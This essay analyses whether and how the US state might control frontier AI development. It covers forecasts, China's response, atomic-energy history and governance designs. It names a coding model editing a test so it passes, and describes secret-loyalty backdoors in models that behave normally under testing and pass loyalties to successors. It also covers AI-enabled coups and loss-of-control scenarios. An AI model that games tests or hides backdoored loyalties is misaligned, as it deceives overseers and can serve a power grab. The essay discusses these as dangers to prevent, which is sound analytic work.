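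If the chance is the same every year, the 20 per cent forecast on Metaculus works out to about 7 per cent a year, and the Kalshi price to between 11 and 12 per cent. Both are higher than the 5 per cent in the model. But the Metaculus and Kalshi questions cover any AI company or project, so taking over a small defence supplier might count. It is also unclear whether the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which left the company's managers in charge, would count as "operational control". All the dated forecasts in the table came before that order.

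Nationalisation accounts for little of the workshop's 34 per cent. Participants gave a 4 per cent chance to a nationalised company building the system, compared with 14 per cent for a government-led consortium and 9 per cent for a single private contractor. They were also very unsure of the total, with an average 90 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 61 per cent.

Different definitions of nationalisation can produce very different forecasts. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* showed a 75 per cent chance of "soft" nationalisation of a frontier company and a 40 per cent chance of "hard" nationalisation. Only two people had answered, so the figures are nearly worthless as forecasts, but the gap between them is still informative. Under the definition in Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, OpenAI could count as softly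 nationalised if two of three kinds of federal oversight applied. Permanent government liaisons with broad authority inside the company would satisfy one. Another Manifold question excluded arrangements like those with military contractors but counted a new government project that became the country's leading AI laboratory, even if the government took over no company.

Prices can also fluctuate too much to show a campaign's effect. Octagon AI found that the Kalshi price fell from 43 to 34 per cent on 16 April 2026 and returned to 43 two days later, but found no explanation for the rise. In June, the market's estimate of the chance that the government would take a stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose from 18 to 64 per cent in three days, according to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*. If a campaign raised the chance of control by one percentage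 point, the effect would be undetectable among such movements.

### How China might respond

If the US government takes control of AI development to stay ahead of China, its lead may not grow as much as it expects. Forethought thinks that pooling Western chips in a single project could speed up American work. A larger lead could let the project slow down when the technology became most dangerous. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try harder to steal the project's model weights, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. And a project meant to beat China would be politically hard to pause. Forethought is unsure of the overall effect, but its best guess is that the race would intensify.

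The date of a merger probably affects how China would respond. If the United States merged its developers several years before AGI, China would have time to build a rival project. If the merger came only a few months before, China could not catch up by itself, and theft or sabotage would become more attractive.

The Cairo Review lists several conditions under which Beijing might nationalise an AI developer. One is evidence that American developers have crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's. Even then, according to the article, Beijing would probably start with stricter licences, compulsory access to models and control over computing power. The article also warns that each government may mistake the other's precautions for preparations for war. Chinese analysts already cite the presence of Anthropic engineers at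 the NSA as evidence that Washington puts security above a company's own values. American analysts often regard Chinese developers as effectively nationalised.

Beijing appears to be tightening its control. On 16 October 2026, four months after the American order against Anthropic, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, they would cover the weights and source code of models above certain performance thresholds. They would exempt open-source technology and research already in the public domain. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that foreigners could still use Chinese models through application programming interfaces, which give customers answers without a copy of the model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*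 (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies while the proposal is pending, which no earlier revision of the export list had required.

This does not prove that China was responding to the United States. Li (2026) wrote in July, in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, that both governments were tightening control of frontier AI. China's Commerce Ministry said it feared that malicious groups would use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, a fear much like the one the Mythos model had raised in Washington. Both governments may be reacting to more capable models as well as to each other. The proposal also covers solar and biomedical technology, so Beijing may partly want bargaining power in trade. The 2020 case is clearer, because China added algorithms to the same list after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American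 business.

American controls on chips may also speed up Chinese efforts. In November 2026 Washington said it would require data centres to get a licence before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that Chinese developers worry about the short term, but that Tencent and Alibaba executives expect the industry to rely more on domestic chips. An early American restriction can therefore slow China at first but leave it less vulnerable to a later one.

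### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for a national race to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, may undermine itself. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive and understand what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race would be extremely dangerous.

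If an American project could make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have a strong reason to stop it before it succeeded, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. Better secrecy would not solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it could not steal the project's results. If it could steal them, the United States would gain little lasting advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

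Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this danger and find a problem with each. China might not realise how important the project is, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide the project, but its data centres and electricity use would be hard to conceal. China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that either country would risk losing it by slowing down for safety.

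Winning could also be disastrous. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. The system would probably give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it. Even if the makers kept control, a few people would have overwhelming power over their own country, which could end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

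Advocates of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this view and rejects it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if the other does. In their example, which uses made-up values, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

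Suppose a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. On average it gets 10*q* by holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, by racing. Holding back is therefore better if *q* is above 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 instead of 10, *q* would have to be above 1/2.

Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect, because the worse a race would be, the less certainty each country needs that others are complying. They think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI by its enormous data centres. That is harder to accept in 2026, because companies also train commercial models in very large data centres. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make inspection harder.

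The best reply is that countries may not be in a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading country and a country behind it, each of which can race or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In this model, the best choice depends on the gap between the countries, the advantage of winning, how certain they are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad each thinks losing control would be compared with the benefit of winning safely.

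If both countries are afraid enough of losing control of AI, each will pause whatever the other does. If they are somewhat less afraid, they may face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. In other cases, the leader pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. If the two are nearly level and neither is afraid enough, the only stable outcome is for both to race, even if both expect it to end badly.

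This reply is strong because it holds even if superintelligence is dangerous, since governments act on the danger they perceive. An official can understand the military value of superintelligence and still think losing control of it is unlikely, or accept that risk, as Michael Kuiken of the USCC did with AGI.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, which makes a mutual pause more plausible. They do not conclude that countries should race. Two of them have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, but in their model such a ban would fail under some conditions.

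The Manhattan Trap's argument also applies to private development. If superintelligence would be militarily decisive, China would have reason to fear one built by a private American company. A government project might look more threatening, but it would let Beijing negotiate with someone who could order American developers to stop.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause is easier to sustain while two countries are unsure whether superintelligence is possible, because neither can be confident of winning a race to build it. That uncertainty should shrink as AI improves. An agreement with China may therefore be easier to reach early than late, unless a serious accident in the meantime makes both governments much more afraid of losing control of AI.

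## Who ends up holding control

An agreement with China to slow AI development would need someone in Washington who could make American developers comply. Who that was would depend largely on the legal tool used to bring the developers under control. Congress wrote the emergency laws for the president to use, so control imposed under them would start in the White House. Under procurement, the department that signs the contracts makes the decisions, and for military AI that is the defence department. A statute can name an agency or create a commission. If the government holds shares in a developer, whoever votes those shares has the power, and under a treaty a group of states has it.

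The table shows who could restrain each holder of control and how that control could end. It includes private control because a campaign that keeps the state out leaves private developers in control.

| Holder | Typical tool | Who can check the holder | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president | Emergency powers, Defense Production Act | Courts; Congress, if it can override a veto | A later president revokes the order, or Congress lets the law lapse |
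| The defence department | Procurement terms | Courts, the president, congressional budget committees | New contract terms or a new secretary |
| An agency or commission | An act of Congress | Courts, the Senate when it confirms members, inspectors general | A new act |
| Whoever votes the state's shares | Public ownership | Other shareholders, company law, Congress | Sale of the shares |
| A group of states | A treaty | Members' votes and their power to leave | Withdrawal or renegotiation |
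| Founders, directors and trustees | A company charter, without state control | Regulators, courts, staff who can resign | A changed charter, or later state control |

In the United States, several of these routes ultimately give control to the president, who appoints cabinet secretaries and can dismiss them. Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic began over his own department's contracts, but within days Trump had extended it to every federal agency. Whoever holds control is independent of the president only if they have something he cannot easily take away, such as a fixed term, voting shares or a foreign government's consent.

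### The scientists and the bomb

The best example of advocates changing who held control is the fight over atomic energy after the Second World War. Almost everyone involved expected the government to control it, but they disagreed about which part of the government should.

The War Department's lawyers started drafting an atomic energy bill before the army had used the atomic bomb. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored it, and on 3 October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass it. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the bill would have given a commission sole custody of atomic materials, plants, patents and technical information. The commission's two most powerful officials, an administrator and a deputy, could in some circumstances have been military officers. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that people who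 broke the commission's security rules would have faced ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine.

May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October, and heard from supporters such as General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project. May's haste helped the bill's opponents. Leo Szilard, whose lobbying had led to Einstein's letter in 1939, and other scientists went to Washington to meet legislators. Researchers at the wartime laboratories formed associations, then a joint federation with a small Washington office and one secretary. The Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to criticise the bill, according to the Nuclear Museum. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown.

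The scientists argued in their petition that the commission would not answer to the president or anyone else, and that its secrecy rules could hide its decisions from critics. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and a large union federation supported them. May conceded a second day of hearings on 18 October, and his committee began revising the bill. But the physicists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer considered the original bill acceptable.

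Senator Arthur Vandenberg then used a procedural manoeuvre to delay the bill in the Senate, and Truman withdrew his support for it. A new Senate committee, advised by the physicist Edward Condon, spent most of November and December learning about atomic energy. The US Department of Energy dates the rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon to 20 December, eleven weeks after Truman's message to Congress. Truman signed an amended version on 1 August 1946, and the army handed over its authority at the start of 1947.

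The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a five-member commission, whose members the president nominated and the Senate confirmed. Members could hold no other job, which in effect ruled out serving military officers. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Act also directed the commission to support independent research and to supply scientists with material for it.

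The armed forces kept a good deal of influence. An officer had to run the commission's Division of Military Application. A Military Liaison Committee had the right to know about all military matters the commission was considering. It could object to a decision through the secretaries of war and the navy, who could take the dispute to the president. The president also decided how much fissionable material to produce each year and could order the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

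The scientists changed who held the power more than they reduced it, and they also didn't get the openness they wanted. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the final Act included the born-secret rule and allowed the death penalty for passing on secrets with intent to injure the United States.

They also had help from people with other motives. The War Department had sent its bill to Congress without clearing it with the Bureau of the Budget or other departments, which gave officials there reason to resent it. John Snyder, who ran the office managing the return to a peacetime economy, told Truman that the bill neglected peaceful uses. Under the bill, Truman would also have lost authority to a commission he could barely supervise. The war was over, so the army could no longer say that delay would cost lives.

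The scientists' main contribution was probably to delay May's bill. If he had got it through in October, officials and senators with doubts would have had little time to act on them. The delay gave McMahon's committee time to write an alternative, and the scientists had knowledge the committee needed. AI researchers could play a similar part if Congress took up a bill for a government project. But many of them own shares in the companies concerned, so legislators might trust them less.

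Civilian custody of US atomic bombs did not last. Truman gave the air force nine bomb cores in 1951, during the Korean War, and by the end of the decade the armed forces held most of the stockpile. Legislators can choose who first holds control, but it may still pass to someone else in a later crisis.

### How a few people could use AI to seize power

A president who wanted to use an atomic bomb needed officers and crews, who could refuse. AI might let someone use great power without the cooperation of so many people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to do this.

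People who try to seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to help them, and coups often fail because too many refuse. If AI could do their work, a leader could replace them with systems trained to obey him. The change might look harmless at first. A government could introduce AI into its armed forces to save money or match a rival, and give the head of state final authority over it because he already commands the troops. He could then give it an order that human soldiers would refuse.

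A less visible danger is that someone at a developer could give a model a secret loyalty, training it to behave normally in tests but to advance that person's interests whenever it could. If the model later helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The armed forces might then buy these systems without knowing they were compromised.

A few people could also gain an advantage by having the best AI before anyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to an unreleased model and gradually start using it to gain power. They could ask it to find weaknesses in government networks, plan a political campaign or design weapons, and nobody outside the group would have AI good enough to detect or counter them.

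With these advantages, the group could take over existing armed forces or build its own from drones and robots. It could also weaken courts and elections gradually, through steps that each appeared legal, and could do so before robots were able to replace soldiers. Davidson and his colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking. In 2026, models were already good enough at hacking to alarm officials, but armies still depended on people.

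It is unclear whether state control would make such a coup more or less likely. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which AI improves so quickly that the first AGI project could dominate the world. Forethought thinks a private company would be the least likely to do this, because its government starts with far more force and could take it over. But if a government is strong enough to stop a chief executive from seizing power, there might be nobody in the country who could stop the government from doing the same. Forethought still prefers government control in this scenario, provided that several democracies share it, because companies did not design their governance to handle political power.

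Protections would need to be set up before a government project began, since a leader who already had the AI could use it to resist them. Davidson and his colleagues recommend training models to obey the law, to refuse to help with a coup, and to refuse to plant secret loyalties in other models. Several independent teams should inspect models, their training data and the code used to train them. Security measures should stop senior executives as well as outside hackers, because executives are among the people most able to misuse a model.

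Davidson and his colleagues also want several independent institutions to have access to the most capable AI. A legislature with its own models and technical staff would be more likely to notice the executive misusing AI. They think armed forces should buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no one person should direct enough military AI to carry out a coup. They would avoid a single project unless it was necessary to reduce other dangers.

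Training military models to refuse some orders could already cause legal trouble in the United States, given the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the restrictions in Claude. A developer could reply that the Pentagon had asked only for lawful uses, and that a model that refused only illegal orders would still allow all of those. But someone would have to decide which orders were lawful, and if that were the defence secretary, the restriction would offer little protection against the secretary's own orders.

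### Checks inside a national project

A government that creates a single project could divide authority within it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would bind the project. Congress would create the board by statute, so the project's director could not overrule it.

A supermajority of the board would have to approve each model before its initial training, before any further training, and before the project used it for its own research. The board would also vote before giving a model access to new systems or data. At each point, the technical team would have to show that going ahead was safe. Any technical employee could stop a training run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people and finally from the board. The president could also order a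 halt. A special inspector general might audit the project, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe.

One of Hastings-Woodhouse's precedents for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, with no more than three from one party. If the AI board had the same limits and a supermajority meant four votes out of five, the president's party could not approve an AI model alone.

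The proposal is weakest on what happens after a model passes the safety tests. The board would judge technical safety and leave strategic decisions to others, and Hastings-Woodhouse puts concentration of power outside the scope of her proposal. The board could therefore stop the president from training a model that might escape human control, but not from using an obedient model against political opponents.

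A president might also replace the board's members, since a fixed term protects them only if the courts enforce it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing them much as members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission are appointed. Trump dismissed one of that commission's members, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and Hanson said it was without cause.

### Sharing control with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Belfield compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which a private American contractor leads the work and allies share the cost. The partnership would begin with one pilot model and grow if that succeeded. Eventually it might absorb the remaining private developers, perhaps by becoming the only customer allowed to buy the best chips.

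Allies would probably not get a vote. Belfield considers requiring unanimity, giving each state one vote, or weighting votes by financial contribution, but each could produce gridlock or let others outvote the United States. He expects Washington to make the decisions after informing or consulting its allies, who could object or leave.

Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. He argues that having to explain decisions to several governments would make a secret or reckless choice less likely. It might also reassure China, because a surprise attack would be harder to organise.

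The allies' right to leave is a weak check, especially late in the project. The Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes most advanced chips, so allies could withhold supplies. But Belfield expects the partnership's data centres to be in the United States, under American security. Once the chips were running there, withholding supplies could delay new data centres but not stop the existing ones. Contributing to the project would also guarantee allies little. Britain gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and Roosevelt promised Churchill in 1944 that their cooperation would continue, but after the war the Atomic Energy Act cut off most of it.

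Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes giving allies votes in the project. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that built the first global satellite communications network and gave members votes largely in proportion to their investment. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says the aim is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

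The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares. The other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries that kept to the rules, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Members would agree not to train any very large model without the project's permission.

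Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds. These include which company develops the AI, when to deploy a model, and what principles to train into it, such as a rule against loyalty to any one country or person. If every share carried a vote, the founding members together would have 67 per cent of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision on their own.

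However, companies could buy shares but not vote them. If the project counted only voting shares, the United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, would have two-thirds of the vote once non-voting holders owned 22 per cent, because 52 is two-thirds of the remaining 78. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, which would prevent the United States from deciding alone. The draft treaty omits that requirement, so a government that signed it as written could have much less influence than it expected.

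The plan supplements voting with physical and technical safeguards. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founding member's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founding members, so that none could run the model alone. These measures would protect allies even if the United States ignored the treaty, which is also why it might refuse them. Forethought concedes this and suggests that each country could instead control a share of the chips, with the power to destroy only that share.

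The treaty would be temporary, and members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought argues that people will design a better permanent system once they have more experience and AI to help them. But a country that gained a decisive advantage in those five years would have little reason to give it up in the negotiations. Forethought's author is also less sure than before that an international project is desirable, partly because AI progress may accelerate less than expected and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

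### Spreading the shares

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which development would stay in one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host government would still regulate the companies and could stop an unsafe model, but it would promise not to nationalise them. Foreign investors would share in the profits and have some say in decisions, so their governments might feel less need to race or to sabotage the work.

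In Bostrom's example, anyone can buy ordinary shares, which carry one vote each. Other shares carry 10 or 1,000 votes, and he suggests restricting these to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Some of the 1,000-vote shares could go to founders. No country could own more than perhaps 20 per cent of the company. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative. But if one share in every thousand carried 1,000 votes and belonged to founders, and the rest were ordinary shares, the founders would hold just over half the votes.

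Bostrom thinks his model would still distribute power more equally than an American national project, which would exclude almost 96 per cent of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96, while global share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and the measure leaves out how people use their influence, such as the ability of an American with no savings to help vote out a president despite having no vote in a company.

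The hardest problem is stopping the host government from taking over a company that has become essential to national security. Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries, and remote switches that foreign governments could use together. He also hopes that wealthy and powerful Americans would defend the company because they owned part of it. But Congress can go back on its promises, and a president who thought the country was in danger might accept large losses for investors. The same defences could hinder a justified intervention, because American officials would find it harder to shut down a dangerous model running abroad.

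### Leaving control with the founders

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public would leave control with its seven co-founders rather than a government or ordinary investors. Under the prospectus it filed in October 2026, ordinary shares carry one vote each but together have only 49.9 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a company belonging to the co-founders will hold a single share with the other 50.1 per cent. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can decide the result.

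The founders' power does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. A separate Financial Express article puts each founder's stake after the sale at about 3.2 per cent of the ordinary shares, which gives each another 1.6 per cent of the total votes. If all seven voted together, they would cast about 61 per cent of the votes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* notes that the prospectus warns investors that the founders' interests may differ from their own.

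Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five independent trustees, elects and can remove a majority of the company's directors. In board elections, the founders' votes count only for the remaining seats. A chief executive who misused the company's models would therefore have to worry about the trustees, at least if they found out in time. The public has no formal say over the trustees or the founders, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* points out that seven people will share power that Elon Musk largely holds alone at SpaceX.

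Anthropic's arrangement also provides for the founders' departure. Fortune reported that their special voting power ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This would make it harder for an outsider to replace the directors quickly. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment to the company's charter can change it.

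This structure would limit how much control a government could gain by investing. If it bought half of Anthropic's ordinary shares, it would have about a quarter of the votes on general matters and no power to choose the trust's directors. Four founders could outvote it. To control the company's decisions, the government would have to change the charter or use a power that does not depend on shares, as the Commerce Department did in June.

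## Whether efforts to influence state control are too vague to act on

Golden shares, commissions, treaties and export orders would each put different people in charge of AI, so a critic might conclude that "influencing state control" is too vague an aim to act on. This objection combines three claims: that "state control" covers too many different things, that nobody knows whether more of it would help, and that no identifiable person can do anything with an observable effect. Each claim, if true, would be a serious problem on its own.

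### One phrase for many policies

Senator Josh Hawley's record shows how little it means to call a politician a supporter or an opponent of state control. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill that would have officials study "potential nationalization". Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, quotes him in June 2026 as disliking the idea of "big government owning Big Tech", though he was slightly more open to a sovereign wealth fund. These views are consistent, since a senator can want a plan for an emergency without wanting to carry it out.

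Other senators had different reasons to doubt government stakes in AI companies. Mike Rounds feared that Washington would tie itself to one company and then find that another had a better product. Angus King saw a conflict of interest in regulating a company whose profits the government shares. Tim Kaine worried that rival bidders for defence contracts would expect the Pentagon to favour the company it partly owned. None of these is a reason to oppose giving the government power to shut down a dangerous model, since it can have that power without owning shares.

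Advocates can avoid much of this confusion by specifying which power the state would have, who would hold it and when. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the homeland security secretary could order a developer to restrict, suspend or shut down a model after certain incidents. The developer would carry out the order itself. Officials could check compliance through audits and inspections but would not have direct access to the developer's servers.

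Someone who "supports state control" might want Senator Sanders's ownership bill, the Kill Switch Act, both or neither, because the two bills would give the state very different powers. According to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, the ownership bill would let the government influence each company's priorities through equal representation on its board. The Kill Switch Act would let officials stop a model in an emergency but give them no say over what the company builds next.

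When a measure takes effect can matter as much as which measure is chosen. If the Kill Switch Act took effect in 2027, developers would have to build a way to shut down their models before a shutdown was needed. The Act would achieve much less if Congress passed it only after a model had copied itself to computers abroad.

Even a bill this specific is vague in places. A few of its triggers are easy to check, such as unintended AI conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. But another trigger is an AI system pursuing a goal its developer never intended, which, read literally, could cover a coding model that passes a test by editing the test. The bill would also require a proportionate response, but officials would have to decide what was proportionate.

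The bill might also exempt a developer that kept its most dangerous model for its own research. It would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, are offered to outside users and earn the company at least $500 million a year. A specific proposal therefore needs to define what would trigger state control and which systems it would cover, as well as which tool would be used, who would hold it and by what date.

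Naming a statute is not specific enough by itself. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, he could have meant making the company fill the Pentagon's orders first or forcing it to retrain its model. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* notes that presidents have used the Act mainly for hardware and industrial capacity, so prioritizing orders would be fairly ordinary, while forced retraining would be largely untested.

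Advocates are often clearer about what they oppose than about what should replace it. In *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, Raul (2026) attacked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic on specific legal grounds but called for "a national policy to govern transformative AI", a phrase vague enough that Thierer and Sanders could both agree to it.

A loosely worded demand can unite people who want very different laws, and the coalition may split once somebody drafts one. Advocates may reasonably stay vague in public while they gather support, but they need to know privately which powers they want, or they won't notice when a legislator offers them something else.

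### One Western project or several

The second claim is about sign uncertainty, not knowing whether a change would do more good than harm. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined this uncertainty for one far-reaching form of control in Forethought's comparison of a single merged Western AGI project with several separate ones. They expected the merged project to work very closely with the US government.

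Davidson and Hadshar first considered racing, which gives companies competing to build AGI a reason to neglect safety. A merger would remove these companies' Western rivals, but they think this would help less than it seems, because teams inside a single project can still race each other and a regulator could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition also does some good, because companies scrutinise each other's models, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products when customers can tell the difference.

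The effect on the race with China is harder to judge. Besides prompting China to speed up, a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative, so it could lose some of the lead it gained by pooling Western chips.

A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would also attract more determined attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready. If it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, its extra staff and buildings would give spies more ways in. Without a merger, the government could still provide strong security to several companies or require them to have it. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger might do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive to try.

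Their greatest concern is that a merged project would concentrate power, making an AI-enabled coup easier. Rival developers have the expertise and incentive to expose each other's misconduct, and competition makes them sell good models to everyone else, whereas a monopoly could keep its best models to itself. A merged project would also be closer to the government, partly because a president can work closely with only so many companies.

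A merged project could have protections against this. It might let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and Congress could forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. But these protections would be policies that the project's leaders could later abandon, whereas companies in a competitive market have to sell good products to survive.

Davidson and Hadshar's main conclusion is that it is "very unclear" whether merging would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. They also say that readers shouldn't be very confident that it would be good.

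Davidson and Hadshar list seven ways that guess could be wrong. A merged project might be the only kind that could protect its weights, regulation might fail to restrain competing companies, or China might not be able to speed up much in response. Someone might design convincing checks on a single project, or a good version of one might be easier to achieve than a good version of several. Merging might be inevitable. Finally, AI takeover or the spread of catastrophic weapons might be so much worse or more likely than concentrated power that preventing them should come first. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, below 10 per cent, and acknowledge that many people put it higher.

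In December 2024, Davidson and Hadshar thought it fairly feasible to regulate competing companies. Two years later, the developers were still working under a voluntary accord, and the Associated Press reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Several well-regulated projects therefore look less likely than they did. So does a well-run single project, since both depend on the US government doing a good job. Davidson and Hadshar had expected good versions of the two to be correlated in this way.

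Most of their uncertainty is about the merger. A rule requiring every developer to protect its weights would not create a monopoly, and it would give China little new reason to race. The rule might still be badly enforced or too expensive for small companies, but officials can study those problems with ordinary evidence. It is fair to say that nobody knows whether a single project would help, but that objection is much weaker against a security rule.

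### Confidence in either direction

Others are much more confident than Davidson and Hadshar. Leopold Aschenbrenner called a government project the only sane option. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that a US national project would be unacceptably dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development worldwide. The table gives their ratings of four scenarios. In it, "lock-in" means that a dictatorship or some other harmful arrangement becomes permanent.

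| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments build the means to halt AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter each other with threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements, but the reasoning behind them is explicit. A national project would have to keep its lead over other countries, keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, keep control of its AI, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab. If each of these seven had a 90 per cent chance of success and the chances were independent, the project would have less than an even chance of achieving them all (0.9⁷ is about 0.48). A plan can therefore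 be dangerous even if no single step looks hopeless. The figures are only illustrative, and a competent government would probably do well at several of these tasks together.

Barnett and Scher are sure that a government takeover would be a mistake, but they support other forms of state control. They consider light regulation extremely unsafe, and their preferred plan would have governments monitor specialised chips and stop companies from training dangerous models, which is more control than American officials have today. Adam Thierer is just as sure that a takeover would be a mistake, and he would reject their plan too.

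Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely people are to lose control of superintelligent AI. Barnett and Scher think loss of control is the default outcome, so they oppose any project that races, whoever runs it. Davidson and Hadshar think it is much less likely and worry more about who would hold the power. Aschenbrenner took loss of control seriously but thought a project with a secure lead could manage the risk.

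Confident people disagree about the answer, and one side may be right, so their disagreement alone does not make both answers equally likely. But both sides rely on forecasts about technology that does not exist yet, and nobody has a long record of making such forecasts well. An advocate would need a good reason to share one side's confidence and ignore the other's.

### Whether anyone can act

The third claim is that no action anyone could take on state control would have an observable effect. This is partly a claim that intermediate goals are missing, meaning goals more specific than "reduce the risk from AI" but less specific than a particular action. For example, requiring developers to report serious incidents is an intermediate goal because advocates could pursue it through a federal bill, a state law or a contract.

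Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that the field did not know which of these goals to pursue. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing them with experienced colleagues and found that they agreed very little about which would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely. The foundation therefore had trouble finding projects worth funding.

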